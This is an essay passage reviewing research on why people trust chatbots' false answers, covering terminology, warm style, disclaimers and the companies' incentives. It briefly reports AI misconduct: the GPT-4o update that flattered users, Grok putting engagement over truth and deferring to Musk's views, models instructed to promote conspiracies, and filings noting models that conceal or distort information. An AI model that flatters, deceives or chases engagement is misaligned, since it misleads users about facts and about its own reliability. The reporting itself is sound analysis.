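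The machine video did make people more critical in one respect. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched this video agreed with it 57.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for all participants. When Theta was consistent, they agreed 87.3% of the time, slightly more than the overall 85.2%. The result is encouraging because they hadn't become suspicious of everything. They either noticed the contradictions more often or took them more seriously.

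But besides avoiding human-like words, the machine video explained how a model produces text, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater do in their paper. The result therefore supports teaching people how chatbots work more directly than it supports replacing the word "hallucination". Readers can also see a contradiction on the page, a warning they don't get when a false answer is consistent. Participants as a whole agreed with Theta no less often when it was wrong than when it was right, and when it was wrong they answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly.

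Using Theta's answers seemed to weaken the companion video's effect. Among people who had watched the video, those who rated cognitive capacities after working with Theta gave an average of 5.41, while those who rated them before gave 5.83. Theta was unusually unreliable, so using a more reliable chatbot might not weaken the video's effect.

### Which mental states go with trust?

"Human-like" can mean clever or able to feel, and people respond to the two differently. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, with 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their minds. The advice came from people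 who had taken the test earlier, so it was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When it contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 for consciousness and for twenty other mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and their average rating was 59. The other ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness, and averaged 12. About 43% of participants were certain that ChatGPT had no conscious experiences.

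People who rated the chatbot's intelligence higher took its advice more often. Among those who attributed little experience to it, people who rated its intelligence ten points higher switched to its advice about three percentage points more often. Higher ratings for experience were associated with slightly less switching, and there was strong evidence against a positive link between attributing consciousness to the chatbot and taking its advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional adviser to be biased or unpredictable, though they add that feelings might count in its favour on a question about a relationship.

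In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater used the example of a Google employee who came to believe that a chatbot was sentient. The population task suggests that such a belief poorly predicts whether someone will accept a chatbot's factual claims. A more relevant example would be a user who thinks a chatbot has no feelings but knows nearly everything.

The task also shows why surveys of trust can mislead. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took its advice slightly less often (a correlation of −0.10). A survey alone would have made it look as if believing a machine is conscious makes people rely on it more. But people's stated trust in ChatGPT on the population questions did track how often they switched (a correlation of 0.58).

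As Freire and colleagues point out, the study doesn't show that attributing intelligence to ChatGPT caused anyone to take its advice. Someone who has found it useful may both call it intelligent and follow it. A high rating for "knowing" or "memory" may only mean that people judge the system to be usually right, much as they can rate a chess computer highly for planning without supposing that it has a mind. If so, the link between intelligence and advice-taking is not evidence about anthropomorphism. The twenty states also didn't include honesty or a wish to be right, which the Glasgow authors think misleading words suggest.

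### The missing test of "hallucination"

No published experiment seems to have compared what people do after seeing the same false answer called a "hallucination", an "error", a "fabrication" or "bullshit". The Glasgow argument is that particular words do harm, so it depends on the choice of word changing how people respond. The objections to "hallucination" that Freire and colleagues review are about what the word implies, and they don't measure whether readers draw that implication or check answers less because of it.

 

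*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of the word "error". In the study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice had put people in hospital. In one version, it "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure, while in the other it generated the recommendation. In the first version, Dr. A.I. also "tried" to give accurate advice and "knew" about users' symptoms, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "error".

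Students then rated responsibility from 1 to 100. The AI averaged 49.9 in the first version and 49.1 in the second, and the company averaged 72.1 and 69.3. Differences between the versions appeared only in statistical models that included students' experience with AI. In those models, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when it had "made an error". This version was also associated with less responsibility for the company, although the company's unadjusted average was slightly higher there. This is weak evidence about blame because the sample was small and the results were uneven, and the students did not say whether they would trust Dr. A.I.

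Experience may also affect how people respond to descriptions of other machines. Petersen and Almor describe a study by Kopp and colleagues in which factory workers thought a robot was more human-like if they read that "Paul" waited patiently during lunch than if they read that someone had switched "UR-5" to idle mode. A later study of technology students, using somewhat different methods, did not find this effect.

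*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares reactions to hallucinations, factual errors and biased answers. Participants' trust that the chatbot would be right next time depended on the kind of fault, but didn't differ significantly between hallucination and bias. Because the faults themselves differed, the comparison doesn't show whether giving the same fault another name would change people's reactions.

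A proper test would warn each of several groups with a different word, saying that chatbots sometimes "hallucinate", "make errors", "fabricate" or "bullshit". It would then give everyone the same mixture of true and false answers and record which ones they looked up. Including true answers would show whether a word made people better judges or just made them reject everything. The test would also need a group that got no warning. Hearing that chatbots "hallucinate" tells people that chatbots state falsehoods, so it could make them more careful than no warning would, even if "bullshit" worked better.

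Until someone runs that test, the third step is a plausible conjecture with little experimental support. Human-like presentation can change beliefs about a chatbot's mind, but none of these experiments shows that it raises stated trust overall, and the one that measured reliance found no overall change. The Glasgow philosophers could reply that a few minutes of reading can't undo years of hearing that computers think. Hou and colleagues also say that small effects may build up. But the only figures so far on change over time show declines, whereas steadily accumulating anthropomorphism would produce increases. Average ratings of language models' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between Chen and colleagues' two studies, and Colombatto and colleagues found lower ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness in 2024 than in a survey the year before. The samples differed, so these declines may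 not be real.

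## Do people accept false answers because they read well?

Most people would distrust an email from their bank if it was full of spelling mistakes. Bad writing is an imperfect sign of bad information, but readers often have little else to go on. They can't rely on it with chatbots, which write true and false sentences equally well. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues that the ways people judge more familiar sources don't transfer easily to chatbots, which makes it hard to know when to believe one.

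In experiments so far, articles and videos about chatbots had little measurable effect on how much people relied on chatbots. The chatbots' own text could matter more, since people are reading it when they decide whether to believe it. If it does, replacing the word "hallucinations" would not address the main reason people accept false answers.

### Fluent answers

Communication scientists in the Netherlands found that users rate an eloquent AI system that gives incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Users may have noticed the errors and lowered their ratings, but raised them by the same amount for eloquence. The result suggests that good prose can make up for errors in users' ratings, but it doesn't show how often good prose makes people believe something false. That presumably depends on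 what they already know, since readers who are new to a subject can't recognise the errors.

A study from the University of California, San Diego, offers apparent evidence that fluent text changes what people do, though its participants only said whether they would buy a product and spent no money. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, 2025) reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, the 70 participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary of a positive review, and 52.3% of the time after reading an original. The 32% is therefore roughly the gap in percentage points, and the summaries made people about 60% more likely to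 say they would buy.

Live Science also reports that the models hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products, but the hallucination test used news reports, so the figure doesn't show that false claims sold the products. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes asking models whether news reports were true, including reports of events after the models' training had ended. On the strictest measure, a model had to accept the true report and reject a version that said the opposite. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Llama-3-8B succeeded 26% of the time on older news and 21% on newer news. The models were small or already old, and UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* confirms that the final study still included GPT-3.5-turbo,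 from the first generation of ChatGPT.

It is also unclear whether the summaries misled anyone. The researchers suspect that models change the tone of what they summarise, and the earlier version does contain many such changes. But when the models summarised Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which should have made people less keen to buy. A simpler explanation is that a favourable review's verdict is easier to see in a short summary than in the review itself. If so, readers were responding to clear writing, and they may have understood the reviewer correctly.

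### Friendly answers

To isolate the effect of a human-like style, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied a chatbot's style and kept the facts the same. In their experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each person saw three correct and three incorrect answers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a neutral or a warm chatbot for the whole experiment.

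To make the warm answers, they had the model rewrite the neutral ones with emojis and emotional words, then added "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot wrongly answered the *Anopheles* mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. A careful reader could have rejected that answer without looking anything up, because *Anopheles* is not a single animal. Yazan and colleagues suspect that warmth has most influence when people are unsure. The comparison understates the difference between a friendly chatbot and a truly impersonal one, because participants rated even the neutral version 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.66 for the warm one. But the warm version's "Amazing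 question!" is flattery as well as human-like talk, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Participants could check any answer by using a button that opened a Google search or by consulting other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer, wrongly assuming that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never checked.

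People who consulted another AI source answered correctly more often, but people who visited ordinary web pages did not. This may be because the researchers had given the chatbot the most common misleading answer in the search results for each question, so people who turned to Google were likely to see the same mistake again.

In an experiment with health advice, a more conversational style also made false information seem more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes how Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Sundar thinks the style had this effect partly because a conversational answer seems tailored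 to the person who asked. Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the same style would also make people more willing to accept good advice.

Liao and Sundar gave some participants a small warning icon, some a button they could press to check the answer, and some a button they had to press before continuing. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it. They may have been suspicious already, but that can't explain why trust also fell among those who had to press it. Checking outside an experiment usually takes more than one click, so fewer people would probably bother.

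### Answers that admit doubt

Human-like wording can make people more careful when it expresses doubt. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people rely less on wrong answers and judge more accurately which answers were right. The questions were medical, and participants could look things up. But Yazan and colleagues point out that people with access to the AI still answered less accurately overall than people without it.

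This counts against removing all human-like language from chatbots, as Emily Bender and Nanna Inie come close to recommending. A program could instead print "low confidence" beside an answer. But the wording matters less than whether the doubt appears beside the answers that most need checking. A chatbot that put "I'm not sure" before every answer would not help readers choose which ones to check.

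General warnings, like the warning icon, have the weakness of alerting readers to a possible error without identifying it. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, in some cases with a general disclaimer that the chatbot's training data was uncertain. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

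Do and Geyer tested more precise signals on 148 people, who read AI-written answers about people's lives. Suppose an AI writes that a man "studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", and the part about Paris is doubtful. One version highlighted the doubtful part, another highlighted the reliable part, a third replaced the doubtful part with "[..]", and a fourth made it vague, so that the man moved "to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the AI more when it removed the doubtful part or made it vague than when it highlighted either part, and they did not think the answers were worse.

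That extra trust may have been deserved, because human checkers had identified the errors beforehand and the edited answers were more accurate. A company would have to rely on software to find the errors, and an answer with only half of them removed might look just as trustworthy. Unlike a highlight, which shows the reader where to look, vague wording also hides that anything was doubtful, so the method that earned the most trust is a poor way to encourage checking.

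There is less evidence about first-person wording on its own. Three master's students at Aalborg University varied both how certain a chatbot sounded and how it presented itself, but with 24 participants, their experiment could detect only large effects.

### Good arguments for false claims

Style is only one of the things that persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Over four experiments, models arguing for a theory substantially raised belief in it, models arguing against it lowered belief, and truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for a conspiracy also rated the model as more informative and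 collaborative than those who heard the case against, and they reported more trust in AI.

Costello and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of relevant evidence. These participants were therefore responding to evidence, as critical readers should, and not simply to a friendly manner. Their mistake was to accept the evidence without checking it, and a plainer style might not have prevented that.

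Other results were more encouraging. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced large changes in belief more often than arguments for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for one. Participants also wrote practice social media posts. Arguments against a conspiracy theory greatly improved these posts, while arguments for one had little effect on them, so people did not pass on everything that had swayed them. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

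These models misled people because the researchers had told them to. Costello and colleagues note that similar studies have found few falsehoods in ordinary use. According to a review they quote, fears of ChatGPT becoming a "bullshit generator" have not come true, at least for prominent scientific questions. Their experiments measure how easily people would accept falsehoods from a chatbot, not how many they encounter.

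### How wary users are

Many people become more careful after a chatbot misleads them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% had noticed one. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 31% reported a significant loss, 20% a minor loss and 49% no change.

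Not everyone in the 49% was complacent. One participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning" and so had little trust to lose. Only six people expressed unrestricted trust. The 31% included people who learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. One of them wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", but it is unclear how long that feeling lasted.

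Users also object to errors as they happen. The thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025) examines conversations in which users noticed a chatbot's mistake. The conversations come from *WildChat-1M*, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some users contradicted the chatbot, and others tested it with questions to which they already knew the answer. Because the thesis covers only conversations in which users noticed a mistake, it doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed.

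That number could be large. More than half of the people in Ryser and colleagues' survey who had noticed hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Errors in a well-organised, plausible answer would be harder to recognise this way. Another 14% of users weren't sure whether they had come across a hallucination.

Doubt doesn't always lead to checking either. Ryser and colleagues cite a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked it. The surveys had different respondents and questions, but together they suggest that many users know chatbots can be wrong and accept their answers anyway.

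Some people have thought about when to trust a chatbot's answers. One participant would trust an answer completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. Another still trusted ChatGPT 90–95% because its answers were usually very good. Like trust in a railway departure board, this second person's trust is based on a record, not on friendliness or good prose, and it doesn't require believing that ChatGPT cares about truth.

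A chatbot's track record can still mislead someone who rarely checks its answers. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its user notices only half of its errors, the user will think it is right 95% of the time. Fluent and friendly answers could make errors harder to notice, so a chatbot's style may affect trust both directly and by making the chatbot seem more accurate than it is.

### Accepting twenty statements

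A chatbot can be reliable on each statement and still mislead someone who accepts many of them. If each statement has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, the chance that 20 statements are all true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A reader who accepts all 20 therefore has about a 64% chance of accepting at least one falsehood.

| Reliability of each statement | Chance of at least one falsehood in 20 | Chance of at least one falsehood in 100 |
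|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% makes someone who accepts 20 statements much less likely to believe something false. But if the improvement leads them to accept 100 statements instead, they are almost as likely as before to believe something false.

Real errors are not independent, since a chatbot that invents a reference may build on it in later replies. When errors cluster like this, a reader is less likely to encounter any but may accept several at once.

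It is reasonable to check a chatbot less when it is more accurate. Suppose that checking a statement takes two minutes and always exposes an error, and that acting on a false statement wastes an hour. At 95% reliability, accepting a statement unchecked wastes three minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. At 99%, it wastes only 36 seconds, so checking takes longer than it saves. If an error would waste ten hours, the average loss is 30 minutes at 95% and six minutes at 99%, so checking is worthwhile in both cases. Whether it is uncritical to accept an answer unchecked therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the chatbot. The participant who trusted answers completely when it was "ok to be wrong" was roughly following this rule.

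A reader can also become less careful and still end up better informed if the source becomes more reliable. Someone who reads 20 statements from a source that is right 95% of the time, and checks half of them, will accept 0.5 false statements on average. With a source that is right 99% of the time, a reader who checks none of the 20 will accept only 0.2. But if that reader accepts 100 statements without checking, the average rises to one.

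The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take all their questions from a public collection of ones that two competing models had both answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them. So they wrote five of the six questions themselves, using small details and conflicting sources to make chatbots fail. Anyone checking such an answer has to deal with the same details and sources.

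A chatbot's high average accuracy can also lead people to trust it too much on the questions where it is least reliable. Suppose someone asks 95 common questions, which the chatbot answers correctly 99.9% of the time, and five obscure ones, which it answers correctly 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy is about 98.9%, and weeks of good answers to common questions would give the user reason to be less careful. But about nine in ten of the expected errors are in the answers to the five obscure questions. The user would catch far more errors by checking those five answers than by checking five at random, as long as the chatbot's confident tone didn't make all hundred look equally reliable.

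## Who gains when chatbots are presented as human-like or truth-seeking?

Companies decide how to advertise their chatbots, how the chatbots word answers, and whether they flag doubtful ones. If people use a chatbot more because it seems knowledgeable or friendly, its maker usually gains. But a company can profit from a choice it made for another reason, so critics need other evidence to show a motive, such as an explanation from the people who made the choice.

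### Selling answers without the checking

Hicks, Humphries and Slater noted in 2024 that companies hoped chatbots would replace search engines and assist doctors and therapists. Much of the benefit to customers would be saved time, which checking the output reduces. Suppose a solicitor needs an hour to summarise a contract. A chatbot writes a summary in two minutes, and comparing it with the contract takes another 35. The solicitor saves 58 minutes by trusting the summary but only 23 by checking it.

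A company therefore has a more impressive product to sell if nobody counts the 35 minutes. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, warns shareholders that leaving out what people spend on checking AI makes it easy to exaggerate what it adds to productivity. In *Learning from AI’s Bullshit*, the philosopher Ethan Landes (2025) recommends treating AI as a useful but untrustworthy helper and limiting chatbots to questions whose answers users can check for themselves, such as whether a piece of code runs or a moral argument holds up. This is sensible advice for users, but it would rule out much of what people want from a search engine or an expert.

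Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 that using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic. Yet two months earlier, on OpenAI's podcast, he had said that people trust ChatGPT a great deal even though AI hallucinates, and that it should be a technology people don't trust that much.

Anthropic made a similar promise in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The company told investors that the "cognitive capability to reason, analyze, synthesize, decide, and create" could now be produced at scale, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Bender and Inie would presumably object to all of these verbs. But the claim may well be sincere, and "reason" is not obviously an exaggeration now that AI systems have helped to prove some of the hardest theorems in mathematics.

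Anthropic also sells Claude to financial advisers. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), the product launched in September 2026 with partners including the broker Charles Schwab. It also describes other firms connecting Claude to their clients' accounts and financial plans. The head of one partner, Flourish, said advisers could spot issues such as excess cash and act on them "in a fraction of the time". Anthropic emphasises that people must still review and approve investment recommendations and messages to clients, and it recommends a version of Claude that keeps audit logs.

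Anthropic sells something close to expert advice and tells its customers to check it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it wants them to skip the check. The pressure to do so may come from the customers, who are paying to save time. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that human oversight can fail under pressure to improve productivity, but it mentions overreliance only once, in passing.

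### Keeping people in the conversation

People who use a chatbot at home can usually leave whenever they like. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, says retention in consumer AI businesses is "behavioral rather than contractual". Customers stay out of habit, so these businesses have a reason to make conversations pleasant. PitchBook contrasts them with Anthropic, which gets about 80% of its revenue from business customers.

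*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes features that could encourage such a habit. Chatbots remember details about their users, use phrases such as "I'm here for you" and often end an answer with a question that offers several ways to continue. The question makes it easy to go on but doesn't invite the user to dispute the answer. Some people start by asking for help with homework and end up discussing their mental health in the same window. The paper also cites research linking intensive use of chatbots for companionship with lower well-being, although unhappy people may be more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship.

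These features would be good for business, but that doesn't show why companies chose them. OpenAI has publicly explained one such choice. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it appeared to like it. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later wrote that the ratings had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

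By its own account, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts, and reversed the decision once the results were public. The episode shows how a company can end up with an ingratiating chatbot without anyone intending to build one. Many users also wanted a friendly chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, they complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

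But those users may not be typical. Myra Cheng, who led the AnthroScore study, wrote *HumT DumT* (2025) with Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky. They used the probabilities a language model assigns to text to score how human-like the tone of chatbots' answers was, and applied the score to collections of answers that people had compared. In many contexts, people preferred the less human-like answers. The more human-like ones tended to sound warm but low in status, which would be a drawback in a product that companies compare to an expert. They also found a way to make a model's tone less human-like without reducing the model's performance.

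This is good evidence against the idea that human-like text always sells best. It is weaker evidence about which chatbots people keep using, because someone who prefers the drier of two answers might still return more often to a chatbot that remembers their name. The incentive to make chatbots human-like probably also varies between products. A company selling companionship can hardly do without a human-like manner, while one selling contract summaries may lose nothing by dropping it.

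### Does it have to be a chat?

Ghosh and colleagues argue that companies didn't have to make conversation the main way of using AI. AlphaFold predicts protein structures and FourCastNet predicts the weather, both without a conversational interface. Older general-purpose tools also let users see more of the reasoning. A search engine returns a list of pages for the user to compare. A spreadsheet that calculates the monthly payment on a £200,000 mortgage over 25 years has a cell for the interest rate, and changing it from 5% to 6% raises the payment from about £1,169 to £1,289. A chatbot might give only the £1,169 figure, and the user would have to ask what rate it had used.

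A single answer also leaves out the alternatives. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which models from several developers, when asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of the same two answers. Someone who asked three chatbots might take their agreement as confirmation, although it could result from similar training. References don't necessarily help, because they can give the impression that the system has already checked the answer.

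Some of the harms that Ghosh and colleagues attribute to chatbots have little to do with conversation. People could also make deepfakes with a menu-based program, and a popular AI search engine would need data centres too. The specialised systems can't replace chatbots. AlphaFold, for example, can't tell anyone whether a rash needs a doctor. Ghosh and colleagues accept that chatbots have real benefits, such as making complex knowledge available to people who don't know a field's methods or software. Companies may have settled on chat mainly because so many people find it easy to use.

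Their argument still matters to the Glasgow case, because the format creates much of the impression of a knowledgeable speaker. The same model could answer a medical question with a table of passages from named sources, without using the word "I". This would change what users see more than replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" in newspapers would. Ghosh and colleagues, who draw on other researchers' studies, don't test whether people would check the table more carefully.

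### The decline of medical disclaimers

Companies can also make a chatbot seem more authoritative by removing its warnings. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested how often models said they were not qualified to give medical advice. They collected 500 questions from common internet searches, covering symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. In early 2025, they asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times.

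| Year of release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Models from five developers | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

The direction is clear, but the trend rests on four yearly averages, and the first comes from a single model. Disclaimer rates also differed greatly between developers. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%.

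Sharma and colleagues also showed models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs, while the other three models gave almost none. The average over all four models is about 10.4%, so the reported figure may have a misplaced decimal point. The share of image answers with disclaimers therefore seems to have fallen by about half, and nearly all the disclaimers in 2025 came from Gemini.

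Sharma and colleagues also defined disclaimers narrowly. They did not count advice to see a doctor, so a model that wrote "ask your pharmacist before combining these" would score zero, although that sentence may be more useful than "I am an AI". They also used the models through the interface for software developers, whereas people who open ChatGPT itself have long seen a warning under the text box that it can make mistakes (a word Hicks, Humphries and Slater might dislike) and that they should check important information.

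Sharma and colleagues can't say why disclaimers declined, because the companies don't publish how they control such messages. They suggest that models may favor fluent conversation and user engagement. Training on ratings could have this effect, even if no manager ordered it, if people mark down answers that begin with a warning. Or developers may have thought better models needed fewer warnings. On the medical images, models that diagnosed more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64).

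The old disclaimers did not reliably show which answers were risky. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake could lead to poisoning. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, worded according to how serious the case is, so people would have to judge from the wording which answers to check.

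### A fault in a working product

According to Landes, technology companies like to call false output "hallucinations", a word that implies that something that usually works has gone wrong. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, argues in the university's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* that the word makes a predictable failure look like an almost charming human quirk, and so "lets developers and companies off the hook". The word also helps companies commercially, because people will pay much more for a product that occasionally fails than for one that works only by luck.

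Landes and Marwala describe an effect the word "hallucination" might have, but this doesn't show that a company chose it for that effect. Researchers were using the word in the 1980s, long before companies sold chatbots, and companies adopted a term their engineers already knew. OpenAI deliberately kept using it after noting in its GPT-4 report that it might give people the wrong idea, but a company might do that simply because everyone else in the field used the same word.

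"Hallucination" is also an odd choice for a company that wants to play down a fault, because the word is memorable. More than four in five of the language model users surveyed by Ryser and colleagues had heard of hallucinations. Probably far fewer would have heard of "factual inconsistency", one of Marwala's suggested replacements. OpenAI uses the word "hallucination" and has still published a detailed explanation of why standard training and scoring reward guessing, although Marwala complains that the word makes errors seem like mysterious glitches. Another of his replacements, "model confabulation", is borrowed from human psychology, like "hallucination".

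Whether the word misleads buyers also depends on how often the product fails. "An occasional fault" fairly describes the 2% hallucination rate that OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra, but not the rate of about 30% that Claude Opus 4.5 had on Fan and colleagues' difficult questions, even with web search. The same model can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another, and buyers can't judge from the word alone how reliable it will be for them.

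### "Truth-seeking" as a slogan and a rule

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, has gone further than its competitors by making concern for truth a selling point. Musk said that year that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and xAI has advertised its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The phrase combines the two impressions that worry the Glasgow authors, that a chatbot pursues truth and that it is a kind of person.

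xAI commits itself to very little by calling Grok "truth-seeking", because it gives no error rate and no test that Grok could fail. It gave some idea of what it means by the term in May 2025, when it published instructions telling Grok to be extremely sceptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to hold to truth-seeking and neutrality. Scepticism may help a person who can investigate further, but a model that merely gives less weight to mainstream sources could become less accurate, because on many subjects those sources are the best available.

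In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions, which had told it, among other things, to reply to posts like a human and keep the replies engaging. The company said these instructions had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values. This explanation is unusually direct evidence that the promise of a human-like chatbot can conflict with the promise of a truth-seeking one. Users then noticed that the new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed its instructions again.

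The same month, President Donald Trump made truth-seeking a condition for language models that the US government buys. His executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires models to answer truthfully when a user seeks facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A second principle, ideological neutrality, bars developers from building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include both principles, and a supplier that violates them and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

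The order describes a program as seeking truth, but its requirements mostly concern what the program produces. A system with no mind could meet them by giving accurate answers and marking the doubtful ones. The first requirement, like Fisher's definition of mindless bullshitting, covers only requests for facts or analysis, so a poem would be exempt. Most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty goes beyond them.

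The order is hard to enforce. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works, and to give users a way to report answers that broke the order's principles. It set no maximum error rate, so a supplier could meet the documentation requirements with a model that was often wrong. The order also lets the government judge what is neutral, which gives companies a reason to avoid answers that officials dislike, even if those answers are true.

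Despite Grok's failures in July, the agency that negotiates purchases for the US government agreed in September 2025 to offer it to federal agencies for 42 cents each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had made similar agreements without calling their chatbots truth-seeking, so the slogan doesn't seem to have been necessary for the sale.

### What a false answer costs the seller

Companies can also lose money when their chatbots are wrong. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that a harmful event involving its AI could lead to lawsuits, damage its reputation and drive customers away, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Losing customers would threaten revenue that reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Almazora reports that the company also expects possible claims over harms that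 people attribute to its models' outputs, including claims that it failed to warn them. These would include claims from people who relied on a false answer.

Anthropic also warned investors that AI models, including its own, have shown or could show strategic behaviour, and that the signs may include attempts to conceal or distort information, according to EconoTimes. In Frankfurt's terms, such attempts are closer to lying than to bullshit. The warning suggests that Anthropic did not want investors to see false output only as an innocent glitch. But securities law gives companies strong reasons to disclose risks to investors, so the filing is a poor guide to how Anthropic describes the same faults to customers.

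The risk of losing customers discourages errors only if customers notice them. Ghosh and colleagues describe Gell-Mann amnesia, in which people who catch a chatbot's errors in their own field go on trusting it in fields they don't know. A doctor who finds a mistake about a drug may cancel a medical product but still rely on the same model for tax advice. Large businesses can check accuracy better than individuals because they can test a model on their own documents before they buy it and compare it with a competitor's. They are also valuable to keep. PitchBook estimated in June 2026 that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about 40% more each year. A company that earns most of its money from large businesses has a stronger incentive to be accurate than one whose users mostly ask about things they can't judge.

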